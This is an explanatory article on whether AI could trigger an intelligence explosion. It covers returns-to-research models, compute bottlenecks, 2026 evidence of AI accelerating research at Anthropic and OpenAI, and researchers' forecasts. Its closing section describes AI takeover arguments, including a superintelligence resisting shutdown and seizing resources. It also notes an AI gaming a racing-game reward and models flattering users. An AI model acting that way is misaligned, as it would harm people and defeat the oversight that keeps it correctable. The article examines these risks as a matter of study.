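4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current pace of improvement in training efficiency from better software alone.
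5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after 19 months, so the model must fail before then.

If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of chips cuts λ to a third of its value, about 0.47, and r to 0.46. With those values, each doubling takes 46 percent longer than the one before.

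| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 | Length if r = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 92 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 23 years |

Both columns use the same data on past progress. They differ only in whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

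The 17-month figure also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is suspiciously high. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed at 1.39, progress would still accelerate but would take about three years to become ten times faster.

Progress could be fast even with an r below 1, because millions of new AI researchers might make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times better in 300 days. With an r of 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

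Their own best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed stock of chips. Values in the second range could produce either a slowdown or a rapid explosion.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like cooks and ovens in a bakery. Researchers and experiments would be substitutes if enough careful thought could replace most tests, and complements if every good idea still needed a large test before anyone could trust it.

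Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both set at 1 today. If ρ (rho) is negative, the inputs are complements. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2 this limit is 2⁵, so without more chips, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress at most 32 times faster.

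The table shows the pace of progress for three values of ρ, compared with today.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

Sceptics at Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Progress would then slow from that peak, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while extra researchers added almost nothing.

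In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well compute substitutes for employees in AI research itself, studying OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Compute and employees are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

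Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Their second assumed that research needs experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies did not replace experiments with people, so the second estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

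Under the first estimate, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. Under the second, software could grow explosively only if it would do so even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data are too weak to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run.

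### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that figures from the rest of the economy are weak evidence about an explosion. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but automated researchers could become faster and more intelligent as well. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

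Economists find values of ρ closer to zero when they measure over longer periods, possibly because companies need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many tests of a given size. A sceptic can answer that only tests close to the size of the biggest models matter, and those models keep growing. Davidson points out that the number of such tests the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that huge tests are not essential, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers rose rapidly over the same decade and could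 have hidden the effect of a growing bottleneck.

Davidson also notes that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Better scaffolding, for example, needs few large experiments. But the gains from improving scaffolding over several rounds shrank in the experiments that tested this, so scaffolding may not be enough by itself.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, the bottleneck would then make little difference at first but a large one later. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as progress equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, in under a year and without new hardware. The estimate is largely a judgement about what very good researchers could do with a fixed number of chips, which nobody has tested.

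### Generation time

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute.

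Ord shows how much depends on generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. Growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, only if two conditions hold:

- **Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.** If the first takes half a year, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, all of them fit into one year. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so generation time must approach zero faster than this.
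- **The gains add up without limit.** They do not have to grow. Adding 1 to the AI's capability in every generation is enough.

If every generation of AI takes at least a day, capability will be finite on every future date, however much each generation improves on the last. The equations used by Chan and colleagues leave out this limit because they treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain fed back into research instantly.

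A fixed generation time still allows faster-than-exponential growth. If each generation takes three months and the AI researchers stay the same until their successor is ready, the other figures from Chan and colleagues' calculation imply that software becomes about 28 times as efficient in 18 months and 260 times in two years. The efficiency gain per generation rises from 46 percent in the first to nearly 250 percent in the eighth.

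Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can revise its scaffolding in seconds, but training takes months and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. The fastest improvement loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so they would probably run out of gains quickly.

In one plausible course he describes for an explosion, progress is exponential while humans do the research, then speeds up as AI shortens each generation. When generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then levels off as software approaches some limit.

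Burtsev (2026) finds a similar limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a reproduction number that resembles the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. The number rises with the research ability that an improvement adds and falls as further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The reproduction number is also the most the effects can multiply by in a cycle, however quickly researchers work within it. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effects can grow at most 2.25-fold a year if each cycle takes six months, and about fivefold if each takes three.

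Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Hiring more people can speed up research without raising the reproduction number, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Several companies that learn from one another can form a self-amplifying system even if no single company could sustain one alone. The reproduction number can fall back below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

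### Before AI can do everything

The simplest models start from the point where AI can do all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines the earlier period, when some tasks still need humans. He divides progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute).

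An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but research has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and the lower one must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

He estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

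The capability figure comes from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. Tadepalli combined the growth in time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This may be too high if real AI research includes a larger share of long projects than METR's 96 test tasks. At the pessimistic end of his range, each doubling automates only 30 percent, but the capability return is still about 1.4 if his other inputs stay the same.

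Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only compute for running AI researchers, so it leaves out a possible shortage of compute for experiments, which could easily push an efficiency return of 1.07 below the threshold.

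Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much AI must help researchers before progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1.
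2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For research effort to double as well, each point must make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

They put the current figure at about 9 percent and rising, based on how much AI engineers say coding agents speed up their work. By this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but could be soon.

The threshold is very sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which AI has already passed. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small models is only 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to over 40 percent. The growth in research inputs is uncertain too, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend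 running AI for research.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow or brief. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where results can be tested quickly, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. It might also exhaust one kind of improvement. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, further research can at most double its speed. But better AI also brings in money for more chips and data, which could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

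### How large an explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much progress would follow once AI can do all AI research. It gives about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would fit in more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, from software and chips combined. Three years at that pace is equivalent to about 1,000 times more training compute, and is the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

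The estimates come from many simulations using four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Range | Middle value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys, interviews and simple models |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | One measurement, then several adjustments |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years' worth | 11 years' worth | Comparison with the brain, and guesswork |
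| Doublings in pace when parallel researchers double | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumption |

The first input is how much AI progress would speed up if 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each human researcher. Five researchers gave guesses ranging from 2 to 20 times, though nobody has experienced such conditions.

The third begins with an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations while learning over a lifetime. The model assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10,000 times as many, so training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. It then adds guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the brain, for example through better teaching material. Forethought calls this a massive remaining uncertainty.

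Only r starts from a measurement, an estimate of 1.4 for image classifiers. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. It lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. It then multiplies by 9/16, giving about 1.7, to replace Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time for classifiers with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Finally, it cuts r to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation.

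The forecast's main measured evidence is therefore the classification record, and most of the rest of the forecast is based on judgement. Without the doubling for capability, the middle value of r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial speed-up.

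## 2026: signs of acceleration, and the forecasts drawn from them

In 2026, leading AI companies began to publish evidence on how much of their research AI was doing and how quickly their models were getting better. This evidence bears more directly on how fast AI might improve AI than the classification record does.

### Code written by Claude, and research led by it

Anthropic has published several figures on its own use of AI. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported higher figures from an October securities filing, which also showed each engineer contributing over 45 times as much code per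 day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A more informative measure is a test in which each new model tries to speed up the same training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. However, AI does best at this kind of task because a program can time the result.

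In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covered more than coding. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

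By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of the work from general instructions while a human supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. The exact shares depend on Claude's judgement of its own role. The increase is more convincing than the 26 percent figure itself, because if Claude consistently overrated its role, the February figure would be inflated too.

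### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

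According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing.

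Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
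| The index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to explain the company's progress as a single jump with the release of Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the public models could reach that conclusion.

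METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's growing help accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in pace, and other causes for the rest. METR thought these other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check this attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reported finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check that either. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

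Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The private evidence did not always support Anthropic's public account. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

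### Why faster research is not yet a self-sustaining loop

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If programming takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research becomes at most 1.7 times as fast. At Anthropic, the two seem only loosely connected. Code per engineer rose to more than 45 times its 2024 level, while METR estimated that the pace of progress had only about doubled.

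Research can also speed up without starting a loop. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research and then gets no better at it. The company makes two years' worth of progress every year, but the pace rises no further. In a self-sustaining loop, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

METR's assessment does not test for such a loop. It rules out faster growth in compute but does not hold compute fixed, and Anthropic's supply of chips and staff continued to grow. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback was getting stronger but was still too weak to sustain itself.

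Even so, doubling the overall pace may require researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the necessary speed-up. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
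2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and experiments do not speed up, the increase in labour has to be the square of this figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

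Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast.

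The answer also depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the overall pace rose only 1.4-fold, as it did when METR included other developers, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers would need to work about 3.2 times as fast, before allowing for harder problems. But Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of only a third in research, which would turn Cotra's square into a cube and raise the range to between 8 and 27 times.

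Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the third step also works against compounding. If a company needs ever more research labour to maintain its pace, part of each improvement in AI goes to meeting that need, and acceleration continues only if AI improves by more than that.

### Time horizons

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced it in March 2025, when the best models managed about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

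The older trend was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, puts that at roughly threefold growth a year and the faster trend at roughly tenfold. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of companies' compute spending and can no longer grow so quickly. On this account, the faster trend comes partly from a temporary boost in one kind of training. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

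The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because few of the test tasks were long enough to challenge the model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which the public data cannot rule out.

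A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the starting figure of 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings. If the trend continued at 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach a working month in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. At seven months per doubling, they would take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the first date moves by about four months in either direction and the second by about eight.

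This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that success on METR's tasks carries over to longer ones. Even if both assumptions hold, a model would finish month-long tasks half the time when the tasks are well defined and someone can check the answers, which is a different skill from choosing what to work on for that month.

Forecasts of time horizons have also gone wrong unexpectedly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

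### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Test scores depend on which tests people choose. Pretraining loss measures something more basic, which is how well a model predicts unseen text after its main training. If the model gives probability p to the word or piece of a word that comes next, its loss on that piece is

loss = −ln(p)

and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. Raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

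OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, included its record of how well successive base models predicted OpenAI's code. METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

This is surprising because the usual relationship between compute and loss implies a slowdown. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10 percent. A loss of 1 then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, in shrinking steps of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.08. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall by less each year. A much faster fall requires much faster growth in compute, better training methods or better data.

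The record does not show which of these was responsible, or how much AI contributed. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it did not think this had already happened. The data are still important because they show OpenAI's language models themselves improving faster, though people continued to direct the research. In most of the experiments on self-improving agents, the language model never changed, and the gains soon shrank.

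Earlier progress in pretraining had also been rapid. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, equivalent to halving it about every nine months.

### Sceptical readings

Three sceptical arguments from 2025 and 2026 bear on these data. The first is that rising spending on compute and research explains the gains of recent years. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) made this argument and added that nobody had ever observed sustained recursive self-improvement. By its figures, annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

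Shrinking gains on MMLU, like those on ImageNet, are weak evidence because the leading models were already close to the maximum score. The paper's other main evidence is a graph of steadily falling loss with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of compute, using an established formula relating loss to compute. The calculation leaves out any change in the pace of algorithmic progress, so the line would have looked just as smooth if AI had been speeding up research.

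The newer data fit the argument less well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and OpenAI's measured loss fell faster in 2026. El Louadi's point that human researchers had conceived every major advance in AI design was better supported. In late 2026, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

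Ramez Naam, who had argued years earlier that designing minds gets harder as they become more intelligent, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He drew on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their central figures, 9 percent against a threshold of 15 percent, differ by less than a factor of two.

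Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report and OpenAI's loss data, both from November, are evidence against that. However, they come from two companies, and METR found a smaller acceleration when it included models from every developer. Naam had said that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam's next argument is harder to answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles real work inside those companies. The data imply time horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares these with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. The estimate is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, since it comes from a different index and uses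 a stricter 80 percent success rate.

Part of this gap comes from comparing the companies' models with the best model from any developer. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gap was 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Some tasks people give AI at work may also be impossible, an objection he discusses.

Even a 33-fold gap would matter a great deal. A model with a 12-minute horizon needs 9.7 doublings to reach a working month, which takes almost three years at 3.6 months per doubling and nearly six at seven months. Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon was growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend. However, a model that cannot work reliably on its own can still speed up research if people can quickly spot its failures and ask it to try again. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against early full automation than against METR's finding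 that AI already speeds up research with humans in charge.

The study of open-ended research that Salvaggio described, in which AI agents managed the engineering but showed poor judgement, supports the same distinction. The researchers concluded that agents cannot "hill-climb" their way, through a series of small, measurable improvements, to choosing hypotheses or recognising that an approach has failed.

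METR found similar weaknesses in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so these weaknesses may be shrinking. How fast they shrink matters more to whether AI improvement becomes self-sustaining than any further increase in the share of code that AI writes.

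### What researchers and forecasters expect

Many AI researchers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously even before these data appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

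The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed. They found many of them through papers and workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people interested in AI self-improvement were probably more likely to take part.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. Restricting the models to internal use would make an acceleration harder for outsiders to detect, as it already was at Anthropic.

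After METR's report, several forecasters brought their dates forward. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed. Previously, even its most bullish author had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

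Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, but they define it differently from each other. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In October, the Free Press Journal reported his forecast as "It's Soon". Shane Legg gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg. He means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, which is a much lower standard than Hassabis's.

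Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification, expects a longer wait. He gave his forecasts in a debate that Patel published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
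| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
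| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it could do every job in the economy. Erdil's median of 2040 is also closer to the AI Futures Project's forecast than it looks. He gives an explosion about a one in five chance before 2029, while the project gives a comparable level of ability between a one in three and a two in three chance a year earlier. These probabilities differ widely, but neither forecast rules out the other.

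The shorter forecasts are also not independent of one another. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many of November's revisions as responses to METR's report. If METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's contribution to it, several of these forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

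Direct extrapolation may overstate how quickly AI will take over research. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the work Claude already leads probably includes the easiest tasks to hand over, and the remaining tasks may depend more on the judgement that models still lack.

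Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the most alarming forecast of the month. According to Mowshowitz, he said AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. His forecast goes further than predicting rapid progress, because a takeover also requires humans to lose control of the systems they build.

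## From rapid improvement to catastrophe

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. It would end in catastrophe only if something else went wrong. In the best-known account, one AI system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and its goals turn out to be bad for people.

### The decisive-lead argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the whole world. A project might get one by reaching superintelligence only months before its rivals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, gives the main premises, which lead to the conclusion in step 4:

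1. A superintelligent system could bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control.
2. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a system could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any aim.
3. Nearly any aim gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help it succeed.
4. The extinction of human civilisation is therefore a plausible default outcome of an explosion.

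Bostrom's example is a system told to make paper clips. It takes over resources that people need and resists being switched off, because it would then make fewer paper clips. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells the story and adds a small real case, in which an AI trained to collect points in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race.

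*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) goes further and treats extinction as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Companies train a neural network until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Similarly, our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

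Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but tests on a weak AI cannot show for certain what a much stronger one will do. If the first system able to take over has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to fix them.

This is a good argument that an AI's goals could differ from what its developers intended. It is less convincing about how bad the difference would be, since a goal can be slightly wrong without being lethal. El Louadi objects that current models are, if anything, too deferential, because they tend to flatter their users. But flattery also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because developers wanted helpful answers and training partly produced answers that people like to hear.

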